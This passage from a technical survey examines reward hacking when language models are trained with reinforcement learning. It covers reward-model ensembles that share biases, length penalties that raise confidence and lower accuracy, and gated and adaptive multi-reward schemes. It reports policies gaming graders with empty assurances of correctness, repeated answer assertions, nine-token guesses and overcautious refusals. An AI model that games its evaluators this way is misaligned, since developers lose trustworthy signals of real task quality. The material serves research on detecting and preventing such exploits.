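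- **Length and copying.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters that they shared with the post.
- **Missing numbers.** On the third task, where the reward measured whether a summary was consistent with its source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This happened with every member.

Two of the five reward models did not produce the same surge in lists, but they did not penalize lists enough to cancel the other three's bias toward them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but that far from that data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

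Training on the reward for overall summary quality made summaries too long, and training on the reward for factual consistency made them too short. Combining the two rewards would have been a natural test of whether their biases cancel, but the researchers trained on them separately and with different collections of documents.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, optimized much further against an ensemble. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without giving it the right answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the solutions had filled with empty assurances that the answer was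 the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from three other developers. This average is already fairly cautious, because a response needs a high probability of "Yes" from nearly all the evaluators to earn a high reward. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and one assigns it 1 percent, the reward is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 for a response that all four put at 50 percent. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

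Showing a single evaluator the true answer for 1 percent of the training prompts worked much better than averaging four evaluators. It prevented the collapse with only a slight loss of accuracy. The four evaluators probably shared a tendency to agree with confident assertions, so averaging would not have cancelled it.

### Does better weighting help?

If judges share errors, a rule that gives less weight to redundant judges might do better than a plain mean. Afrin and Shihab examined this in two audits of best-of-K selection.

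The first audit used four judges: two versions of DeBERTa, one model based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. Together they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 candidates per prompt, using all four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of the selected response's score by between a third and almost a half, but it narrowed the quality gap between that response and the best candidate by only 10 to 16 percent.

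The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores, so they estimated each of the four errors by subtracting a separate judge's score. If that judge underrates a response by one point, all four estimated errors rise by one point, which looks exactly like a shared error.

The second audit avoided this by using GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. It compared six methods on 120 test problems, each with 32 candidate solutions from a small model that was right about 3 percent of the time.

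| Method | Right answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean of five judges | 12 |
| Worst case | 13 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 |

CARE, which Zhao, Shin and colleagues introduced in *From Many Voices to One* (2025), is the most ambitious of these. It is designed to separate true quality from confounders such as length by modeling how the judges' scores vary together. CARE selected one fewer right answer than the plain mean, and the three highest-scoring rules selected one more than the mean. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. About 44 of the problems had at least one right candidate, so every method missed most of the right answers it could have selected.

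Using more judges helped slightly but detectably. The mean of five judges selected a right answer on an additional 2.8 percent of problems compared with the average single judge (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8 percent). It also reduced score inflation. The experiment covered only one task and one weak generator, so it gives little evidence about how the rules would rank elsewhere.

No weighting rule can by itself correct an error that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges score long answers one point higher. The scores would be the same whether the long answers really are one point better or all the judges share a length bias. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that shared errors cannot be detected from judges' scores without outside evidence or extra assumptions. Looking for disagreement between judges doesn't help, because a shared error doesn't cause any. Graders A and B disagree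 strongly about length, yet their average is sound there, and it is wrong about confident tone, on which they agree.

### What a very large ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) makes the role of shared error precise with a theorem about averaging n reward models, drawn independently from all those a training process might produce. As n grows, the average approaches the process's expected reward, which is the mean score over all the reward models it could have produced. The true reward of a policy trained on the average then approaches that of a policy trained on the expected reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

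The proof first shows that two similar rewards produce policies of similar quality:

difference in true reward ≤ C × standard deviation of the true reward × typical difference between the two rewards.

The standard deviation and the typical (root-mean-square) difference are both taken over responses from the reference policy. The rate follows because the typical difference between an average of n draws and its expected value falls as 1/√n. If no reward exceeds M in size, C is at most e^(2M/β)/β. For M = 1, this upper limit is about 109 at β = 0.5 and about 11,900 at β = 0.25. The guarantee becomes much weaker as β shrinks and optimization gets stronger, even for an ensemble of excellent reward models.

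If the expected reward equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble trains a policy as good as one trained on the true reward. If it doesn't, the ensemble still converges, but to the policy trained on the biased expected reward. A thousand versions of grader A, each with its own random noise, would train the same verbose policy as grader A. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain the shared exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

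The hedging and sycophancy biases that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their reward models suggest that the condition fails in practice.

The theorem applies even if individual reward models are biased, as long as their biases cancel in the expected reward. Opposing length biases would have to cancel for each kind of prompt and at every length. None of the experiments described here tested an ensemble whose members were trained or chosen to have opposing biases. Their ensembles combined models that differed in seed, size or developer. DeBERTa and the four newer reward models come closest to an opposing set, but Fein and colleagues measured their biases separately and did not average their scores.

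## Adding a length penalty to a learned reward

Unlike the ensembles above, a length penalty opposes a bias on purpose. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed amount per token from a learned reward.

### What the penalty changed besides length

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on general instructions. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses, and the training reward was

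Skywork score − λ × (length in tokens / 100).

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed. At λ = 8, a response 100 tokens longer than another must score 8 points higher before the penalty to end up with the same reward.

The trained policies then answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which takes free-form answers. On TriviaQA they also stated how likely each answer was to be right. AUROC measures how well this stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

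| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy, confidence and AUROC almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the deterioration at λ = 8. The size of the deterioration is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 test questions, sampling error alone would give an interval of about ±0.03, so the four seeds must have differed a great deal.

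The policies became more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy.

The experiment also began with little length exploitation to cancel. On general instructions, this reward model's scores rise only slightly with length, and a 256-token cap during training left little room for longer responses. Without a penalty, responses lengthened by 12 tokens. The penalty at λ = 4 brought them back to about their original length, with changes in accuracy and confidence too small to distinguish clearly from noise. The clear damage came at λ = 8, where responses ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. The combined reward favored brevity at that setting, so the result is better evidence about an excessive penalty than about a balanced one.

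### How cutting words could raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution, with the pressure moving from length to confidence. Their explanation combines two earlier findings. Language models tend to write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications. Reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, and higher scores when someone appends a higher confidence figure to an otherwise identical response. A length penalty lowers the scores of hedged answers further. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which reduces the score by 0.7 points at λ = 8.

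The normally distributed features of the worked example show how this could happen. If β stays fixed, adding a penalty changes the average of any other feature by

−(penalty per unit of length × covariance of the feature with length) / β.

Suppose the penalty is 1 point per standard deviation of length and β is 0.5. A feature that has a correlation of −0.3 with length, as confidence might, then rises by 0.6 standard deviations. A feature with a correlation of +0.3 falls by the same amount, so accuracy would drop if longer answers had been right more often.

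This formula has no term for how the reward model itself scores confidence. The correlation between confidence and length is enough to change confidence, even if the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes it. In the actual experiment, GRPO rescales the rewards, so a reward model that favors confidence could add to the effect, but a rise in confidence does not establish that this preference caused it.

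### Other reasons why accuracy could fall

Several parts of the explanation remain untested. The experiment measured the probabilities that the policies stated, but did not count the hedges in their answers. The length penalty did not directly favor higher probabilities, because "0.9" takes no fewer tokens than "0.6". If cutting hedges from ordinary answers raised the stated probabilities, the effect must have carried over to responses that state a probability.

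Lamparth and colleagues also did not check whether the Skywork scores rise with stated confidence on the trained policies' responses when length is held fixed, though they propose this as a further test. Training a policy on the length penalty alone would be just as useful. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model's preferences would be irrelevant to the increase.

The penalty may instead have made answers worse for reasons that have little to do with confidence. Perhaps the policies learned to give less specific answers, or to stop before working anything out. The steady MMLU scores are evidence against a general loss of ability, but a multiple-choice question displays the right answer and needs only a one-letter reply, so a length penalty has almost nothing to shorten. Lost reasoning doesn't obviously explain the TriviaQA results, since the policies were asked for a short guess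 and a probability.

More frequent refusals would also lower accuracy. The researchers did not count refusals, but they consider this explanation unlikely. The rise in average confidence supports their view, because a model that declines to answer would not normally report high confidence.

The penalty may also have overwhelmed the quality signal. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so a large length term leaves less of the advantage to the Skywork score. But this cannot fully explain why TriviaQA accuracy fell to 0.41. Training on the Skywork score alone had left accuracy at 0.56, so losing that signal should have left it there too.

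Lamparth and colleagues call a correction that lowers true reward an overcorrection if no other irrelevant feature changes, and a harmful substitution if one does. The experiment meets the second definition because confidence rose by 0.04. But most of the harm was lost accuracy, and although the data show that a length penalty can damage something other than length, they do not show that the same process raised confidence and lowered accuracy.

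A model trained with a length penalty may exploit the reward through something other than confidence. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other models with the same kind of penalty. Lamparth and colleagues report that quality still declined late in training and that the remaining exploit was overcautious refusals, although the evidence for this exploit consisted of examples without a measured comparison.

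A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. In the GRPO experiment, though, the policies did not become significantly more likely to change an answer when a user challenged it. The untrained model already changed its answer 72 percent of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

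### When the correction becomes the exploit

Testing a penalty at only one strength cannot show what happens as a correction goes from too weak to too strong. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a correction across four training runs, this time with a learned score that favored short answers.

The score came from a critic, a network that predicts how likely a solution is to end in the right answer. Training algorithms such as PPO ordinarily use critics to reduce noise. Li and colleagues trained one on math problems with checked answers, froze it, and used its prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, responses shrank by 73 percent within 100 steps and accuracy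 on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

To correct the bias, the researchers measured how the score changed with length, separately for right and wrong solutions. The groups had to be separate because long solutions really were wrong more often, and the correction should preserve that difference. They then averaged the two curves and subtracted the result from the score, which in effect gave longer solutions a bonus.

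The four runs applied this curve at different strengths. Li and colleagues define the correction's strength as its spread among solutions to one problem, divided by the typical score gap between right and wrong solutions. The accuracies below are percentages on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the policy scored 21.2 before these runs.

| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
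|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The policy exploited the critic's preference for brevity when there was no correction, and the bonus for length when the correction was strong. Linear interpolation between the two middle runs suggests that the two biases balance at a correction strength of about 20 percent. The run closest to that point kept output length almost constant and was the only one to finish above its starting accuracy, though by less than a point on a test of 30 problems.

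There was only one run at each correction strength, and the runs with stronger corrections lasted longer, which gave them more time to drift. But duration cannot explain why the direction reversed, and the uncorrected run changed the most despite being the shortest.

The strongest correction also produced the highest peak accuracy, so the policy learned something useful from the critic's score before accuracy fell. The solutions then filled with repeated assertions of the answer. The average number of assertions per solution rose from 1.8 to 68, and by the end 97 percent of solutions reached the limit of 5,120 tokens. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of assertions (−0.87) than with length (−0.51), so a developer who monitored only length would have had a weaker warning of the decline.

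With the same correction, responses reached the token limit sooner under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can increase the length bonus's share of the advantage.

Li and colleagues stopped the drift by replacing the continuous score with a threshold. A solution earned 1 if its corrected score exceeded 0.52 and 0 otherwise, so a policy gained nothing by pushing a passing score higher. Three runs with this rule kept response length within 13 percent of its starting value for more than 300 steps, even though their length correction was stronger than any in the table. The threshold was not enough without the correction. In a run that used only the threshold, responses shortened by 20 percent in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Combining the two made training more stable but did not produce the highest peak accuracy. Accuracy in the combined runs peaked at 25.7 on average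 and finished at 21.2, where it had started.

### Why a correction fitted on old responses misses on new ones

Li and colleagues' experiment had both of the problems shown in the worked example. The policy can still exploit a bias that doesn't show up in an average, and a fitted correction can become inaccurate once the policy produces new kinds of responses.

Suppose a critic's score falls by 0.10 per thousand tokens among right solutions and by 0.02 among wrong ones. Adding back the average, 0.06 per thousand tokens, leaves right solutions losing 0.04 and wrong solutions gaining 0.04. The researchers found this pattern after their correction. The correlation between score and length was still negative among right solutions, at −0.26, but among wrong ones it had switched from −0.32 to +0.22, so a policy that could not solve a problem could now raise its score by writing more.

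The second problem is that training changes what the extra length consists of. A thousand additional tokens were mostly reasoning in the original solutions, but became restatements of the answer in the run with the strongest correction. The correction still added the bonus estimated from the original reasoning.

Small changes in the training setup can also invalidate a fit. When Li and colleagues lowered the token limit from 5,120 to 4,096, they refitted the correction and then had to multiply it by 1.7 before long and short solutions with the same outcome scored alike. The threshold also became less accurate during the three stable runs. The critic ranked solutions about as accurately as before, but the share of solutions that passed the threshold rose from at most 1 percentage point above the share that were correct to about 5 points above it.

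The same thing happens in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is instead implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Park and colleagues (2024) in which this implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the training data but substantially on the trained policy's responses. An explicit length penalty made responses shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in the implicit reward on new responses in 11 of 12 settings.

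### Corrections built into the reward model

Other researchers have tried to remove the length bias while training the reward model, so that the policy needs no separate penalty. In 2023 Shen and colleagues used a product of experts, training a main reward model alongside a small one meant to learn the preference for length. They discarded the small one before training the policy. ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives one network two output heads. Training makes one head's score correlate with length and keeps the other's uncorrelated with it. Only the second head, which is supposed to measure quality, scores the policy's responses.

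Lamparth and colleagues' survey reports that both methods gave good results in their original experiments. Human judges preferred the product-of-experts policy to an ordinary one about 57 percent of the time, and ODIN's policies scored better than ordinary ones of the same length.

But people sometimes want a long answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a uniform correction removes this legitimate preference too. Its method, ALBM, keeps both of ODIN's heads and adds a third, which sets the weight of the length score based on the question. The paper compares ALBM with ODIN and with data balancing, which evens out the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data. GPT-4o judged the resulting policies against one trained on an uncorrected reward model.

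| Reward model | Policy's mean length (tokens) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data balancing | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The policy averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning and 261 after training on the uncorrected reward. Data balancing therefore overcorrected badly, as did the penalty at λ = 8. ODIN brought length almost back to 198 tokens but did not improve quality overall. It won on questions where annotators had not favored the longer answer and lost on those where they had. ALBM removed half of the added length and won more often than it lost on both kinds of question. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking is tentative.

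A correction can also adapt to the shape of the bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a tiny network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The resulting curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones. They then retrained the reward model to fit human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. They alternated between updating the curve and the reward model so that the curve continued to match the model's bias as the model changed.

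After a statistical adjustment for the judge's own length bias, a policy trained with GRPO on the corrected reward had a 67.4 percent win rate against its starting point, compared with 58.8 percent for a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. Average length fell from 1,285 to 999 characters. The curve itself may account for only a little of the improvement. In a separate best-of-8 comparison, the full method won 72.6 percent of the time, a version with a straight line in place of the curve won 71.7 percent, and the uncorrected reward model won about 68 to 69 percent.

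Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, try to remove every trace of the bias, linear or not. A second network learns to predict the biased feature from the reward model's internal state, and the reward model learns to make that prediction uninformative. They applied this to length, sycophancy and formatting, and report that the trained policies performed better on a range of benchmarks. However, removing information about length can also remove information about how complete an answer is.

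These results show that a correction can shorten answers and still produce a policy that judges prefer. They do not rule out the kind of damage seen with the simple penalty, because a judge may like an answer for its confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found no measurement of the trained policy's stated confidence for any of them.

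## Rewarding correctness and brevity together

Developers also pair brevity rewards with correctness checks, in which a program compares a final answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. These two rewards are complementary more than oppositely biased, since one measures only correctness and the other only length.

Developers add the brevity reward because models trained on correctness alone often write far more than they need to. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while ordinary models need about ten.

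The obvious way to exploit the combined reward is to give a short wrong answer. It earns only the brevity reward, but it is much easier to produce than a solution. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyze when training leads to such answers in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They define multi-reward hacking as the case where the policy that scores best on the combined reward has a lower true reward than some other policy. This can happen even when neither reward is faulty.

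### Why a sum favors the easier reward

In their model, the policy has three options on each problem: produce nothing useful, guess briefly, or work out the answer. A guess is always brief and is right with probability η. Working out the answer also gives a right and brief answer with probability η. Otherwise, the answer is long and is right with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are as follows.

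| Outcome | Guess | Work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Right and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expected sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Guessing wins although it is wrong 90 percent of the time. Both options are equally likely to earn both rewards, so that part cancels. In the remaining cases a guess always earns one point, while working earns one point only with probability ρ. The gap is therefore

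(1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The same argument applies to any symmetric rule that gives some credit for one reward alone, because it gives an answer that is only brief the same credit as one that is only correct. If the true reward puts a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, guessing is worth 0.19 and working out the answer is worth 0.83.

Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update drives the probability of guessing towards 1 from any starting policy, provided η and ρ are below 1. In their example, the policy starts by working 45 percent of the time and guessing 5 percent. Working becomes more frequent at first, but guessing then displaces it and reaches 99 percent after about 10,000 updates. A smaller gap slows the rise in guessing but doesn't prevent it.

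The model holds η and ρ fixed, whereas real training can make a policy's solutions shorter and more reliable. The incentive follows from the model, but measuring its strength requires experiments.

### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on hard mathematics problems. The brevity reward was 1 for responses under 200 tokens and 0 otherwise, and no response could exceed 512 tokens. In separate runs, they replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately bad one for negative final answers, which are correct on only about 5 percent of the problems.

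The table compares the aggregation rules, where C is correctness and B is the second reward. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that at least one of four sampled answers solves.

| Rule | Reward used in training | Pass@4 with brevity | Length (tokens) | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | C | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Sum | (C + B)/2 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
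| Weighted sum | 0.9C + 0.1B | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | min(C, B) | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | C + νB, with ν adjusted during training | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Per-reward normalization | C and B standardized separately, then added | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gate | C(1 + λB)/(1 + λ), with λ = 1 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

When brevity was the second reward, every rule except the gate produced a policy that wrote only an answer template with a guessed number in it. About a fifth of the guesses were right.

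Scoring two of the finished policies under each rule shows that the rules reached this result for different reasons. The policy trained on the sum was always brief and was correct 20.7 percent of the time. The gated policy was brief 70.5 percent of the time, correct 43.8 percent, and both 33.2 percent.

| Scoring rule | Guessing policy | Gated policy |
|---|---|---|
| (C + B)/2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.9C + 0.1B | 0.29 | 0.46 |
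| min(C, B) | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The guessing policy scores higher than the gated policy only under the sum. The gated policy scores higher under the weighted sum and the minimum, but training on either one still led to guessing. This failure comes from how GRPO searches for a better policy, so it does not fit the strict definition of multi-reward hacking.

The minimum rule requires both correctness and brevity, but it gives a long correct solution the same score as nonsense. So the policy earns nothing for learning to solve a problem until its solutions fit into 200 tokens. Before training, only 0.3 percent of responses were both correct and that short, so a group of eight had at most a 2.4 percent chance of containing one. A nine-token guess is correct about 20 percent of the time, which makes guessing by far the easiest way to raise the minimum. Once the policy almost always guesses, it rarely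 samples the worked solutions that could score higher. In the two-reward model, guessing and working both earn η under the minimum, so the reward doesn't favor working.

This structure is common. *DLER* (2025) describes a truncation penalty that gives zero reward to any response over a set length. The correctness-only run effectively had such a limit, since a response cut off at 512 tokens before stating its answer earned nothing. The limit was loose enough for the model to learn, and average length fell from 497 to 310 tokens while accuracy on single answers rose from 5 to 50 percent.

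When correctness and brevity are combined in a weighted sum, giving brevity a small weight limits its influence less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages.

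Li and colleagues calculated how large the second weight can be, relative to the first, before training leads the policy to guess instead of work. They assumed no overlap between the two rewards (η = 0) and a policy that initially prefers working. At ρ = 0.9 any weight below that of correctness is safe, but the limit falls to 0.52 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.21 at ρ = 0.3. If the policy initially prefers guessing, even a weight of 0.001 is too large at ρ = 0.3. Because problems in a training set vary in difficulty, a single weight can be safe on some and not on others. The safe weight can also depend on the model. In the runs with negative answers, a weight of 0.1 worked for Qwen3-4B, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

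The Lagrangian constraint raises the weight ν on brevity while fewer than half of the responses are brief and lowers it once more than half are. After the policy became brief, ν fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the rest of training rewarded correctness alone. The policy was still giving nine-token guesses at the end, probably because it no longer sampled full solutions that GRPO could reinforce.

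**Per-reward normalization.** *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this rule because ordinary GRPO discards information. Suppose one of two responses earns nothing. GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Standardizing each reward separately gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. When training on correctness and length, Liu and colleagues report accuracy up to 6.3 percent higher than GRPO's on AIME problems. But the method still treats an easy reward and a hard one alike. They found that a much easier reward can dominate regardless of the weights, and they recommend granting the easier reward only when the response also earns the harder one.

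Training with the sum does not always reduce a model to guessing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had a 4,096-token budget and solved 54 percent of the problems before training, finished at 58 percent with the sum, compared with 71 percent for correctness alone and 66 percent for the gate. Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy above 55 percent with the sum by fitting its reasoning into fewer than 128 tokens. Another rule, whose GRPO advantages are identical to the sum's, reduced the same Llama model to guessing, with an accuracy below 30 percent. Since the two runs had the same training signal, their different outcomes must be due to chance, so small differences between rules in the table mean little.

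### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

The gate multiplies the brevity bonus by correctness:

reward = C × (1 + λB)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a long right answer 0.5 and a short right answer 1. In the two-reward model with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, working now earns an average reward of 0.505 and guessing 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that, with this reward, GRPO's average update leads to working from any starting policy, for every positive λ, as long as working sometimes succeeds.

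The exact value of λ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25 and 28 percent, compared with 31 percent for correctness alone and 12 percent for the sum. The gate also worked on programming tasks, with a bonus for code that ran in under 60 milliseconds. With the gate, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.595, about the same as with correctness alone, and its programs ran 11 percent faster. The sum gave a pass@4 of 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459.

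On the mathematics problems, the gated policy's answers were 44 percent shorter than those from correctness-only training, but its pass@4 was 5 points lower and its single-answer accuracy 6.5 points lower. Brevity also spread to wrong answers, which received no reward for it. Under the gate, 37 percent of answers were short and wrong, compared with 8 percent under correctness alone. Presumably the policy cannot predict which attempts will succeed, so the brevity it learns from correct answers affects incorrect ones too.

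The gate works only if one reward is trustworthy. If the answer check has a loophole, a response that exploits it also earns the brevity bonus. The gate also provides no signal on problems that the policy never solves. When two rewards matter equally, as helpfulness and harmlessness may, a developer has no obvious reason to make one conditional on the other.

Li and colleagues propose a test for choosing the trusted reward. They train a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. The test selected correctness in all eight of their comparisons, and the other reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But a reward may move the policy little only because the rewarded behavior was already common, so a worthless reward for something the model usually does would also pass.

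### When a long correct answer gets a negative score

GRPO can fail to reinforce some correct answers even when brevity is rewarded only in correct ones. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes a gated length reward that began to suppress correct solutions. Within a group of responses to one problem, a right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers earned 0. These are the same three values as in the gate with λ = 1.

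Let p be the fraction of the group that is right, q the fraction of right answers that count as short, and d the deduction for a long one. The group's mean reward is

p × [q + (1 − q)(1 − d)] = p × [1 − d(1 − q)].

A long right answer earns 1 − d, and its advantage is negative exactly when that is less than the mean. Dividing by a positive spread does not change the sign. The condition is therefore

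p > (1 − d)/[1 − d(1 − q)].

When d and q are both 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, so a group of 16 crosses it with 11 right answers.

| Right answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Long right answer minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 12 | 0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| 16 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

A steeper length penalty makes a correct response's advantage negative sooner. *DRPO* gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. The penalty cuts the correct responses' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the longest one's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17.

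Vollmer observed a decline that fits the proposition while training a 10-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science. Between steps 40 and 78, as the average pass rate rose past 56.7 percent and more groups crossed the threshold, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 43.9 to 34.3 percent. The median GPQA Diamond answer shrank from 1,122 to 676 tokens. Accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 36.4 to 24.2 percent, or from 12 to 8 of the 33 problems.

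The fix was one line of code that sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Short correct answers still gain probability, and wrong answers still lose it. Vollmer used this change when training other specialist models but never repeated the run that had declined, so timing is the main evidence that the sign reversal caused the decline.

A negative advantage for a correct answer is not always a mistake. When all 16 answers are correct, their advantages must sum to zero, so any preference for shorter answers gives some correct ones a negative advantage. That is reasonable when the question is easy and the solution is needlessly long. It does harm if the policy also shortens its reasoning on hard questions, as the GPQA results suggest it does.

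*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another method for protecting hard questions, GRPO-λ, which applies the length penalty only to problems the policy already solves often. The method is meant to prevent the abrupt collapse in accuracy that length penalties tend to cause, often early in training. Restricting the penalty in this way keeps it off hard problems but concentrates it on those where the sign reversal occurs.

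DRPO instead compares correct answers only with each other, so a long one gets a smaller positive signal and never a negative one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way shortened its GSM8K solutions by 77 percent and lost 1.1 percent of its performance. The next-best method shortened them by 68 percent and lost 4.3 percent. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that its method, GR3, often produced shorter answers and better results than plain GRPO. The paper's explanation is that long solutions spread the learning signal over many tokens that contribute little. Shorter answers need not be less accurate, then, if the reward removes padding and leaves the necessary steps.

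### Weights that change during training

Developers could also keep the sum and shift its weights when one reward falls behind. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with fixed, equal weights on three rewards, for correctness, format and length, each between 0 and 1. Between steps 35 and 40 of that run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

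A wrong answer with the right format and length earned two points out of three, and such answers soon dominated the samples. Groups then contained few correct responses for GRPO to reinforce. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9 percent before training to 37.5 percent by the end.

Their remedy recalculates each reward's weight from three factors:

shortfall = ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all rewards − this reward)))

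volatility = 1 + standard deviation/mean

stagnation = ln(1 + e^(−5 × recent improvement)).

A reward's priority is the product of the three, and the weights are the priorities rescaled to average 1. The algorithm smooths the inputs over training steps to reduce noise. A reward therefore gains weight when it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

At step 40, the correctness reward averaged 0.09 and the format and length rewards each averaged about 0.94. The shortfall factor is 2.9 for correctness and 0.22 for each of the other two. If the other factors in the weights were equal, the weights would be 2.61 for correctness and 0.20 each for format and length. A wrong answer that met the format and length requirements would earn about 0.4, and a right answer that failed both would earn 2.61.

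With adaptive weights, average accuracy rose to 60.7 percent. Format compliance was 70 percent, down from 94 percent under equal weights, partly because longer solutions hit the token limit more often. Fixed weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 for each of the other two rewards reached only 45.9 percent accuracy, so a moderate preference for correctness was not enough. Equal fixed weights gave 54.3 percent accuracy with PPO and 52.5 percent with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. Much of the accuracy loss therefore came from combining equal weights with GRPO.

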